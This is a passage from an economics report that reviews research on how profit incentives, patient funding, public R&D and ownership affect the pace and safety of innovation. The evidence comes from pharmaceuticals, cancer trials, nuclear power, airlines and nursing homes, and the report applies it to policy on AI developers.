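People who earned a share of profits from the start mostly adjusted the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more, but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept a thorough record of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on later profits. The gap between 40% and 60% is also not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the evidence is stronger for deferring rewards than for removing them.

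The threat of closure undid much of the benefit. When Ederer and Manso kept the deferred scheme but ended the game early for anyone who did badly in the first ten periods, only 45% of the remaining players finished at the best location. Offering a payment to anyone cut off raised this to 65%. An AI company whose investors may leave after a bad year faces a similar threat.

This supports patient funding, but only weakly supports non-profit ownership. The most successful group still worked for profit, though the profit came later. Every discovery in the game made money in the end, while some safety research never will. A patient investor could also fund long-term capability research. Studies of real scientists with long-term grants are better evidence of the effects of public funding. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University,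 was due to end in April 2026, but the trial registry lists it as ongoing.

### An experiment that would test the profit incentive

None of these experiments varied the profit from winning a race in which speed could harm other people. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could be adapted to do this, but changing the £2 prize would not be enough. At a maximum risk of 60%, the game is a stag hunt whether the prize is 10 points or 10,000, because a setback destroys the prize along with everything else. The new experiment would also need to give players something to lose that doesn't depend on winning.

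Suppose each player starts with a stake, and a setback to the winner wipes out both players' earnings and stakes. The maximum risk is 30% in every group. One group plays for a prize of 100 points with stakes of 50 each, and another for a prize of 25 with stakes of 87.5 each, so the total number of points is the same. With the original round payments and an average of nine rounds, players who never change their choice can expect the following points.

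| Player's choice and rival's choice | Large prize | Small prize |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 109 | 109 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 120 | 94 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 83 | 83 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 39 | 65 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the prize is large and a stag hunt when it is small. If people chose Unsafe equally often in both groups, that would be evidence against the claim that a smaller prize slows a race.

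The experimenters could then vary the owner's objective separately. Some players would keep their winnings, as investors do. Others would get a fixed fee while their winnings went to a charity, and a third group would get the same fee with instructions to put safety first. Pairing a cautious player with one who plays for profit would show whether the profit-seeking player slows down in response, a question on which the race models make different predictions. Using small teams instead of individuals would make the players a little more like firms. Adding a third option in each round, which gained no steps but lowered the risk for both players, would show who is willing to support safety research.

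Combining each of two prizes with each of three objectives would require six groups. Based on how much players varied in the original experiment, each group would need about 360 people to have a good chance of detecting a five-point change in Unsafe choices, and more than that because partners influence each other. The total would be over 2,000 people, at least six times as many as finished the original race.

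## Measured effects of profit and public funding on research

Economists estimate how money affects research by studying cases where the reward for research changes for unrelated reasons. For example, a large generation may reach middle age and need different drugs, or an administrative rule may send grants to one field instead of another. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where records of new drugs and clinical trials go back decades.

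### How many new drugs a bigger market brings

Large markets attract research, but a good new drug also creates its own market, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that market size drives research. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) used the American baby boom. As that generation aged between 1970 and 2000, demand shifted from drugs young people take to drugs middle-aged people take. Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to estimate each age group's spending on each category. They assumed these spending habits stayed constant, so their measure, "potential market size", changes over time only with the number and incomes of people in each age group.

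They compared this measure with approvals of new drugs in the United States. When a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 3.8%. The number of drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the country rose by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 5.9.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues reached a much smaller estimate in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014). Using sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007, they projected each drug's revenue over 20 years from the typical sales pattern in its class. To avoid counting revenue that new drugs had created, they used only the revenue that could be predicted from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. On average across classes, a 1% larger market brought 0.23% more drugs with new active ingredients. The article published in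 2015 gives the same figure. A simpler model that assumes every class responds equally gives 0.10%, with a confidence interval of about 0.075% to 0.145%.

Dubois and colleagues compare their result with the older paper's elasticity of 4, which they find hard to believe because it seems to imply that each extra drug costs less to develop than the one before.

Much of the gap disappears when both estimates use the same measure of market size. Acemoglu and Linn found that actual use of drugs rose by about 4% for every 1% increase in potential market size. Dividing 3.5 by 4 gives an elasticity of about 0.9 with respect to the actual market, close to the proportional response that their theory predicts. This figure is rough because both numbers have wide margins of error, which together allow anything from about zero to 1.8, and because some of the growth in use may be due to the new drugs. The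 two papers' results are therefore statistically compatible, although one best estimate is still about four times the other.

The older estimate is the more fragile one. When antibiotics are excluded, the response of all non-generic drugs falls from 3.8 to 1.7 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The newer estimate uses better revenue data but depends heavily on guesses about sales in unobserved years. Dubois and colleagues add that their use of worldwide data may matter, since profit margins are probably higher in the United States.

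### A 20% fall in expected revenue

If a tax or price control cuts companies' expected revenue by 20% and the elasticity is constant, the number of new drugs is multiplied by 0.8 raised to the power of the elasticity.

| Estimate for drugs with new active ingredients | Elasticity | Fall in the number of new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn, potential market | 3.5 | 55% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, converted to the actual market | 0.9 | 18% |
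| Acemoglu and Linn, potential market, without adjusting for period | 0.41 | 9% |
| Dubois and colleagues, average across classes | 0.23 | 5% |
| Dubois and colleagues, one elasticity for all classes | 0.10 | 2% |

The 55% in the top row is the effect of a population change that reduces potential demand by 20% and actual use by much more, so it would be the wrong number to quote for a tax.

Most of these estimates compare categories within the same period, so they count it as a response when a company moves its chemists from a shrinking market to a growing one, even if total research stays the same. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for period, which lets growth in the whole market count too, the elasticity dropped from 3.5 to 0.41. They take this as a sign that total research may respond quite differently from the mix of research across categories, but warn that many other things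 affecting drug approvals also changed over those 30 years.

A tax on every AI developer would resemble shrinking the whole market, because a developer could not escape it by switching from chatbots to coding tools. The estimates by Dubois and colleagues compare classes within periods, so even 5% could be too high for an industry-wide tax.

However, a fall in revenue may reduce research spending more than it reduces the number of new drugs. Dubois and colleagues interpret their results with a model in which companies keep entering a market until revenue just covers their costs. A market with 20% less revenue would then support about 20% less spending but lose only a few per cent of its new drugs, because companies would drop the expensive projects first or duplicate each other's work less. Dubois and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Giaccotto and others in which a 1% rise in drug prices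 led to 0.58% more research spending. At that rate, a 20% fall in prices would reduce spending by about 12%.

Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examines changes in US policy that made certain vaccines more profitable, such as a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. For every extra dollar of annual revenue that companies expected from vaccines against a disease, they spent about 6 cents more a year on research into them. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, a critique of a plan to promise drug companies a market in advance, interprets Finkelstein's results as showing that large firms responded by testing vaccines that already existed, while the small firms that do most of the inventing came in only after a larger market had lasted for some time.

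If AI companies behave similarly, a fall in expected revenue would mostly delay products that are nearly ready. It would have less effect on research into entirely new methods, at least at first.

Evidence from medicine gives decent support to the first of the report's four claims, that weaker profit incentives slow development. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. A modest cut in revenue probably produces a modest slowdown.

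### When the pay-off is far away

A drug patent lasts 20 years, including the time the company spends testing the drug. If testing takes 18 years, the company has little time left to sell the drug without competition. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies cancer treatments to measure how much research companies don't do as a result. Drug research that takes this long is the closest measured parallel to AI safety research that won't earn money soon.

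Cancer suits the question because trials usually have to show that patients live longer, which takes more time when the patients would have survived for years anyway. Budish and colleagues give two prostate cancer trials as an example. A company paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for advanced cancer, while the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for early cancer.

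One study matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 to survival rates for 201 groups of patients, defined by the organ where the cancer began and how far it had spread. A five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. More than 17,000 trials were for cancers that had come back, and only 523 were for prevention.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers might attract fewer trials because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating them. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators accept blood counts as evidence that a drug works, so a company needn't wait to see how long patients live. For these cancers, better survival went with more trials, not fewer. Among patients with poor survival, for whom the shortcut saves little time, blood cancers attracted about as many trials as other cancers, which makes it less likely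 that blood cancers are just easier to study. From this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that each extra year of delay reduces research by 7 to 23%.

Public funders also favour quick trials, though less strongly. The regressions imply the following pattern for cancers with equal numbers of patients.

| Who pays | Trials when 10% of patients survive five years | Trials when 70% survive |
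|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 38 |
| Public funders | 100 | 52 |

Each row starts at 100, so the table compares how fast the numbers fall, not how many trials each side funds. The difference between the two slopes is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted longer than 20 years, and essentially all of them had public sponsors.

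Some of the preference for speed in publicly funded research is reasonable, because a treatment that arrives sooner helps people sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore treat only the additional drop among companies as a sign that private research is distorted. The records name a sponsor for only about half of the trials, but this would bias the comparison only if the missing names were related to survival. A more serious problem for extrapolation is that public agencies may fund slow trials because companies don't. Without companies, the agencies would have to pay for the quick ones too.

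Even so, this is the best evidence I know of that public money reaches work with distant rewards, though only to a limited degree. A government that replaced company funding with its own and changed nothing else would still get a research portfolio that favoured early results.

The blood cancers suggest that companies would have more reason to pay for AI safety research if an early measurement reliably predicted whether a system would be safe years later. But a poor measurement could do harm. In men with prostate cancer, higher levels of a protein called PSA go with more extensive cancer, but the protein doesn't cause the cancer to progress, so a drug could lower PSA without helping anyone live longer. Similarly, a developer could improve an AI system's safety score without making the system safer, and competition for customers would tempt it to do so if that were cheaper.

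Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. They can't say how much of the distortion comes from the fixed patent term and how much from impatient managers or investors. This gap is crucial for AI because developers protect their work mainly through secrecy and speed, so a bias caused by impatience would carry over from medicine, while one caused by patents mostly would not. The comparison also fails for safety research that will never produce anything to sell.

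### Research after a stock-market listing

Impatient shareholders may discourage research, and one way to study their effect is to look at companies that list on the stock market. In *IPOs and Innovation*, Bernstein (2012) explains that theory alone can't show whether a listing helps or hurts research, because it makes raising money for research easier but also exposes the company to market pressure and may lead employees to leave.

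Companies that go public differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison would mislead. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Their decision depended partly on how the Nasdaq index moved in the weeks after they filed, which has little to do with the quality of their research. After companies went public, their own patents became less influential, skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced weaker work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new people and buying inventions from outside. Bernstein estimated the decline in novelty at 50% in a 2011 draft and about 40% in the published article.

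*Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) reports a compatible result from a separate study. Companies introduced more innovations after they went public, but those innovations were more conservative.

Anthropic's listing makes this evidence timely, but the comparison is between two kinds of profit-seeking owner and includes no non-profits. The implications for safety are also unclear. A company whose best inventors leave might develop new capabilities more slowly, or it might lose the people who wanted to work on speculative safety ideas. Inventors who have just become rich may also leave for reasons unrelated to shareholders' patience.

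### What happens when the government pays

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied what companies do with the results of that research. Their method relies on the fact that some research areas get more NIH money than others by chance. Committees of scientists score the applications in their own field, and the institutes that fund research on particular diseases then look at how each application ranked within its committee. One of two equally good applications can therefore be funded and the other rejected, depending on what else their committees reviewed.

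An extra $10 million in public funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by companies. Roughly half of these patents were for a different disease than the one the grant targeted. Public money thus seems to have added to private invention instead of replacing it.

The NIH patents show that public research ends up in private products, often in areas the funder was not targeting. This benefits medicine, but it weakens the case that public money will slow AI. A grant to study the inner workings of language models, for example, could well help companies build stronger ones.

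More recent work supports the same conclusion with a weaker method. In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay and a partly different team examined the patents behind drugs approved since 2000. More than half of the drugs had a patent that cited research the NIH might not have funded with a 40% smaller budget. These drugs might still have been developed under that budget, since a citation can be incidental and somebody else might have done the research.

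Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied spending on defence research in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, which first appeared in 2019. Governments raise and cut defence budgets mostly for political and military reasons, and the changes affect some industries, such as aerospace, much more than others. This let the economists separate the effect of public money from governments' tendency to back industries that are already doing well. They found that when public research funding for an industry rose by 10%, companies in that industry raised their own research spending by about 5 to 6% (4.3% in the 2019 draft), an effect known as crowding in. Companies in the same industry in other countries also spent more.

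If the last finding holds for AI, a government that funds more AI research at home could also increase it abroad, which matters to the debate about races.

The percentages are harder to apply to AI, where private spending far exceeds public spending. If the government paid for $1 billion of an industry's research and companies paid for $10 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in over $500 million of private money, which is already a lot. If the government paid for only $10 million and companies still paid for $10 billion, the same percentages would imply that an extra $1 million brings in just as much, which is implausible. For AI, the direction of the effect is therefore a safer guide than its size.

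In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens followed changes in the budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. They found that non-defence research raised the productivity of American business in the long run, but found no such clear effect for defence research. Defence research could still lead companies to spend more on their own research without making the wider economy much more productive.

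### Higher pay or more research?

Government research budgets can grow much faster than the supply of trained researchers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used US survey data on pay to show that a significant part of extra federal research spending went into higher salaries. He concluded that conventional estimates might overstate the effect of public funding by 30 to 50%.

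Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field spends $100 million a year on salaries and a new grant programme adds $10 million. If pay rises by 3% as employers compete for staff, the field can afford 6.8% more people, not 10%. Employers that received no grant also have to pay 3% more, so some will cut back, and this crowding out does not appear in grant accounts.

Moretti and his co-authors looked for higher pay and concluded that most of the extra private spending in their data went to more research staff. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a single industry can grow without raising pay very much by hiring from other industries, as when an aerospace company hires engineers from the car industry. A country that expands research in every industry at once can only hire from abroad.

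AI safety looks more like Goolsbee's case, at least for now. Few people have experience of the work, and companies building the most capable models compete for them. A large, sudden grant programme might mostly move researchers from company safety teams to universities at higher pay. A programme that also paid for training would take longer to show results but would add more researchers. Similarly, a public laboratory trying to buy advanced chips when supply is tight must either outbid another buyer or wait.

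### When private money takes over

Tania Babina, Alex Xi He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied the reverse case, a loss of public funding. They followed researchers at 22 American universities in narrow fields where federal funding was suddenly and temporarily cut by at least 40%. Private money replaced part of what the researchers lost. They published less, and the missing publications tended to be the better and more basic ones. They were less likely to start technology companies. They patented more, but the patents were of lower quality and more often owned by private firms.

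Total funding fell in these cases, so not all of the change is due to who was paying. Some of it may reflect researchers taking whatever money was available. But a shortage of money alone would not explain the rise in company-owned patents, which more likely came from companies paying for work whose results they could keep.

This supports the earlier argument about appropriability, since a company that pays a university team for safety research has some reason to keep the results private. Public funding seems to be more reliable at keeping research open than at keeping its pace slow.

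### Patient grants

The lemonade-stand experiment in the previous section suggested that people explore more when they aren't penalized for early failure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested the same idea on working biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011).

The study compared two ways of paying for research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit, appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction, tends to be lenient at the first review, and gradually winds down funding for those it drops. A standard NIH grant pays for a particular project, usually for three to five years, and is harder to renew if the project fails. The study covered 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards.

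After adjustment for earlier achievements, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the others, and 96% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The scientists were not assigned at random, and the institute is good at picking people who are about to do well. It also gives them more money, so the 96% is probably an upper estimate of what patient funding alone achieves. Both funders are non-profit or public, so the profit incentive can't account for the gap. The terms of the grant matter, and a public agency can set terms that demand quick results.

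Patient grants can pay for speculative capability research too, so a funder who wants only safety research has to choose topics or people accordingly.

### Racing for credit

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races without profit among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Those who finish first get credit rather than wealth, and the credit helps them publish in better journals and get better jobs.

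Structural biology has unusually good data on research quality because researchers deposit each structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of how well the structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew beforehand to predict how important each structure would be. The structures predicted to be more important attracted more competing teams, and this competition led the teams to finish faster and do worse work.

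Work on important proteins might be poorer because they are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics consortia, which are large, mainly publicly funded groups that aim to solve many protein structures and release them to everyone. Their scientists depend less on publishing first. The link between a protein's importance and rushed, poorer work was weaker in the consortia. Difficulty should have affected consortium scientists and others alike, so the comparison suggests that the race for credit caused the poorer work. The comparison is imperfect because consortia also differ in their equipment, their routines and the proteins they choose.

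This is probably the most relevant result for the proposal to take profit out of AI. Most of the rushed teams were academics, many of them with public grants, so they raced even without shareholders. Working in a job where being first mattered less seems to have helped. A government that sets up an AI laboratory and judges its director by whether the laboratory beats the companies should expect the laboratory to rush.

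In another 2025 article, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured how much academics lose when another team beats them to a result. They compared teams that had been working on the same structure at the same time. The losing team's paper received about 20% fewer citations and was somewhat less likely to appear in a leading journal. It received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. Structural biologists who answered a survey overestimated the harm of being beaten.

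In Gan's race model, a 55 to 45 split of citations is a small prize. Both teams keep 45 and the winner gets 10 extra, so the prize is 10% of the total, compared with the 50% that Gan assumes for AI. Citations don't capture the whole prize, since a promotion may depend on one famous paper. Scientists cut corners anyway, perhaps because they overestimated the prize. AI executives could be making the same mistake. If so, evidence about what second place is worth might slow them down a little, without any tax.

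### What carries over to AI

The drug estimates can at least give a sense of scale for a project that would last 18 months, the length of the full-speed takeoff in Gan's model. If the project's pace responded to expected revenue as the number of new drugs does, a 20% fall in revenue would delay its end by about four weeks with the elasticity of 0.23. With the converted elasticity of 0.9, the delay would be about four months, which would still give society little time to prepare.

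AI companies may respond more strongly and much sooner than drug companies. Acemoglu and Linn infer that drug research reacts to market changes 10 to 20 years before they happen, because development and approval take so long. An AI developer can change how it uses its chips within weeks. It also pays for much of its computing with money from investors, who are buying a share of future profits, whereas an established drug company can pay for research out of current sales. If investors lowered their expectations, the budget of a company that burns as much cash as OpenAI could soon shrink.

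However, if computing has diminishing returns, as Gan assumes, the effect on pace would be weaker. Spending could fall a lot while progress fell less, much as in the drug industry.

The small number of AI firms is a bigger obstacle to any forecast. The drug estimates average over hundreds of decisions by many companies, where one project more or less changes little. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, and we can't predict from an average elasticity in medicine whether a 20% fall in revenue would leave them all in the race or push the weakest one out. In Gan's model, the weakest developer's exit would make a catastrophe much less likely.

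Dubois and colleagues point out that drug markets are rarely winner-take-all, because patients differ and several drugs for the same illness can sell side by side. When a market is smaller, fewer companies enter it. This is consistent with Gan's result that a flat profits tax doesn't change the pace of a race, because the drug studies capture lost investment, which Gan's model leaves out. A general tax on AI profits could therefore slow research by leaving less money for chips, while companies remained just as eager to beat each other with the chips they had. The drug studies don't test a tax on the winner's extra profit, because they measure the size of whole markets rather than the gap in profit between first and second place.

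## Measured effects of ownership and competition on safety in other industries

The drug studies count new products, so they can't show whether companies under pressure to make money are more dangerous. Records from nuclear power, airlines and health care are more useful for that, because researchers could compare accidents or deaths under different owners or at different levels of profit. The results are mixed, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether an accident costs the operator money, whether a regulator inspects, whether the operator is short of cash, and whether buyers can see quality.

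### When an accident costs the operator money

From the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition, and about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved, though some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

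An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's dissertation *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors. It compares changes at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at reactors that investor-owned utilities kept. The two groups had similar safety records before the sales. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from her standard errors.

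| Safety measure | Change after sale | Change for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% (−36% to +6%) | −28% (−44% to −9%) |
| Fires | −46% (−77% to +25%) | −54% (−80% to +10%) |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% (−60% to +6%) | −42% (−67% to −1%) |

The sold reactors ran more of the time, so there was more time for accidents to happen, and the last column adjusts for this. The middle column matters more to people living near a reactor, because they care about the total number of accidents. All three intervals in that column include zero.

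Hausman's explanation is that owners lose a lot of money when a reactor is idle. Running a nuclear plant cost about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.1 cents for a fossil fuel plant. If the fossil plant's cost sets the market price, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses roughly $450,000 each day it is idle. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to customers, but the new owners couldn't. Many faults that endanger the public also stop the reactor, so the owners had a financial reason to prevent them. Entergy, one of these owners, used its company jet to fly a specialist and his equipment between reactors to repair a generator.

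Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found much smaller effects after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods in this research. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 made the effect on unplanned shutdowns statistically insignificant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Overall, there is little sign that market pressure made the reactors more dangerous, and only weak evidence that it made them safer.

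The result also depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close an unsafe plant. Poor storage of spent fuel, for example, doesn't interrupt production, so the owner loses sales only if an inspector finds it. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warned that the findings might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant about to close, whose owner has no future profits to protect. She also noted that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. In 2010, the law capped the industry's combined liability for one accident at about $12 billion, with the federal government responsible for the rest.

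*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of US reactor licensing, gives some further support for regulation. Reactors that had longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, although it held after many statistical controls.

### When the operator is short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures.

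This estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with itself in better and worse years. That makes it less likely that the link between profit and safety exists only because good managers improve both.

The effect of lower margins on accidents seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, a 7.6-point lower margin was associated with about 23% more accidents at small carriers. The increase at the largest carriers was about 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The accident data are too sparse to prove that the two groups differ, but reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986 show a much clearer gap.

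Rose suggests several reasons why some airlines may be less safe than others. An airline that can't borrow may put off maintenance or training. One close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, and one that doubts its future has less reason to protect its reputation. Inspectors may also give smaller airlines more freedom. Rose can't distinguish between these explanations with her data. She found no increase in accident risk after 1978, when the US government deregulated the industry and exposed airlines to more competition.

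A later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 suggests that companies in serious financial trouble aren't always the most dangerous. According to a summary by Brigham Young University's news service, airlines were safest when their financial performance was either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which performance differed from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. One possible reason is that a small saving matters most to a manager who is close to a target.

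Both studies measure how much money airlines made, not how strongly they wanted it. Rose's result suggests a risk in taxes and other policies that reduce an AI developer's income without changing its aims. The developer might move more slowly but also be less careful, especially if it was already one of the weaker ones.

### When buyers can't judge quality

Passengers care about safety, but airlines rarely compete on it openly. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that market failures give mainstream airlines little reason to offer different levels of safety.

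Nursing-home patients are in a weaker position, since many are frail or confused and most go to a home nearby. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American homes that private equity firms had bought. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years. Their fund managers typically keep 20% of the profits. The study compared these homes with other for-profit homes, so it measures the effect of a stronger, shorter-term profit incentive rather than the difference between for-profit and non-profit care.

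Death rates rose by only 2% after the buyouts, relative to other homes. However, the homes admitted healthier patients after a buyout, which could hide a larger effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore used how far each patient lived from the nearest private-equity home and from the nearest other home. These distances strongly affect which home a patient chooses but are almost unrelated to how ill the patient is. By this method, going to a private-equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11%, or about two percentage points. That implies around 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years. Their 2024 article gives the same percentage.

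After a buyout, nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours with each patient, and the nursing homes' interest payments more than tripled. Government programmes provided about three quarters of the average home's revenue, at daily rates that didn't depend on quality. Earlier research had found that patients hardly responded to official quality ratings. An owner could therefore save money on care without losing much business. Consistent with this, quality fell mainly in homes that relied heavily on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and in homes with large debts.

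Other studies had different results. One study of five chains in Ohio found little sign of worse care, but it didn't look at deaths. Another found that buyouts improved staffing where homes faced strong competition and worsened it where they didn't. The buyers chose which homes to acquire, so the 11% estimate may not apply to homes they didn't buy.

Hospitals allow a direct comparison between non-profit and for-profit owners. A 2002 review led by P. J. Devereaux pooled 15 studies of American hospitals, covering 38 million patients. Adults were 2% more likely to die in for-profit hospitals than in private non-profit ones. Devereaux and his co-authors suggested that for-profit hospitals have less to spend on care because they must pay investors and taxes. But small differences in how ill the patients were could explain a gap of 2%. *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care* (2008), by Karen Eggleston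 and colleagues, found that the estimated effect of ownership varied with the data source, period and region.

Studies of hospitals that changed their legal form are more informative, but they also disagree. *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (2002), by Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan, found that deaths rose in the first one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, while staffing fell and profits rose. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. In 2014, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that had become for-profit with 631 similar hospitals. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, but changes in death rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

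The gap may be small partly because non-profit hospitals also pursue money. Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) studied a Californian policy that made poor patients more profitable to treat. Non-profit hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit ones. Government hospitals didn't, because local governments took back the extra revenue. A non-profit AI developer that needs money for chips might also chase revenue as hard as a for-profit one, which is a problem for proposals that rely on legal form alone.

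### Contracts that cannot specify quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) offers a general explanation of when private ownership does harm, with prisons as its main example. A government can pay a contractor to run a prison or employ the manager itself, but no contract can specify everything that matters, such as how well guards handle a fight. A contractor keeps whatever it saves on anything the contract leaves out. A state employee needs permission to make changes and keeps little of the gain, so has less reason to save money by lowering quality, but also less reason to look for improvements.

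Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prison contractor can find a saving of 10 through effort worth 4, but the saving does 8 of harm to prisoners. The contractor gains 6 and goes ahead, although society loses 2 overall. A government employee who gets a quarter of the saving minus the harm would receive only 0.5, so wouldn't bother. Now suppose that the same effort would find an improvement worth 12. The contractor can bargain with the government for half of that, which makes the effort worthwhile, but the employee would get only 3 and still wouldn't bother. Private ownership is therefore more dangerous where hidden savings do a lot of harm, and more attractive where new ideas matter.

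The nursing homes fit this argument well, because the owner kept what it saved on staff and the government went on paying. The reactors fit it too, because their owners earned more by keeping them running and inspectors enforced much of what the market didn't reward. The hospital evidence is mixed, since the temporary rise in deaths fits the argument better than the later study, which found no difference. Rose's airline study can't test the argument, because it doesn't compare owners who kept different shares of the savings.

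None of this tests public ownership directly. The reactor and nursing-home studies compare private owners with other private owners, so they are evidence about who keeps the savings, not about whether a state would be more careful. (Chernobyl belonged to a state.)

The four conditions help to explain why the cases came out differently.

| Case | Does an accident cost the operator? | Can buyers see quality? | Does a regulator inspect? | Is the operator short of money? | Safety |
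|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors sold to market operators | Yes, through lost output | No | Yes, and can close the plant | Not usually | No worse, perhaps better |
| Small airlines in lean years | Less so near bankruptcy | Hardly | Yes, perhaps with more leeway | Yes | More accidents |
| Nursing homes after buyouts | Little | Hardly | Yes | Often deep in debt | 11% more deaths |
| For-profit hospitals | Partly | Partly | Yes | Varies | Similar or slightly worse |

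Four cases can't show how much each condition matters, but they do show that safety doesn't always depend on informed buyers, since nobody can tell which power station their electricity came from. Inspections aren't always enough either, since inspectors visited the nursing homes too. Whether a bad inspection has serious consequences for the owner seems to matter more.

### Two kinds of failure at an AI company

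An AI developer loses revenue when customers notice failures and switch to a rival, much as a nuclear plant's owner loses revenue when a reactor is idle. For failures that would drive customers away, a stronger profit incentive probably makes the product safer.

Rare harm to outsiders is more like the nursing-home case. Customers can't see how thoroughly the developer has tested for it, the victims are often people they don't know, and courts may not make the developer pay. A company that closes the team studying such risks saves money immediately without visibly changing its product.

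The other two conditions are only partly reassuring. The United States has no AI regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the White House accord includes audits but no penalties. The leading developers aren't close to bankruptcy, but OpenAI spends more cash than it takes in and depends on investors to cover the difference. Its safety research would be vulnerable if they stopped.

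The reactor example suggests that a regulator could make hidden dangers expensive for AI companies by suspending their sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $184 million a day, so a 30-day suspension would cost it roughly $5.5 billion in revenue. Unlike a court awarding damages, the regulator could act before anyone was hurt.

Developers also have a reason to police each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect reactors and share good practice, because they realised that an accident at one plant could close them all. AI companies face a similar danger, as Anthropic acknowledged in its warning to investors.

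### Disasters too rare to count and safeguards not yet invented

Accident records are a poor guide to the risk of the worst outcomes, even in nuclear power. Hausman's data for 1996 to 2009 cover 1,442 reactor-years without a meltdown. At 95% confidence, that rules out only an average risk above about one in 480 per reactor each year. If the plant sales had doubled the risk from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000, the data would not have shown it. Hausman instead assumes that fires and unplanned power changes become more common when the risk of disaster rises. The same assumption is harder to defend for AI, because a model that causes few problems in everyday use could still be dangerous.

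The operators in these industries also knew most of what they had to do to be safer. They could hire more nurses, train pilots better or repair a generator, and the studies measure whether they did more or less of it. Much AI safety research is an attempt to find safeguards that don't exist yet. A regulator can't require a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its users until somebody invents one, and threatening a company with suspension would not by itself give it the knowledge to do so.

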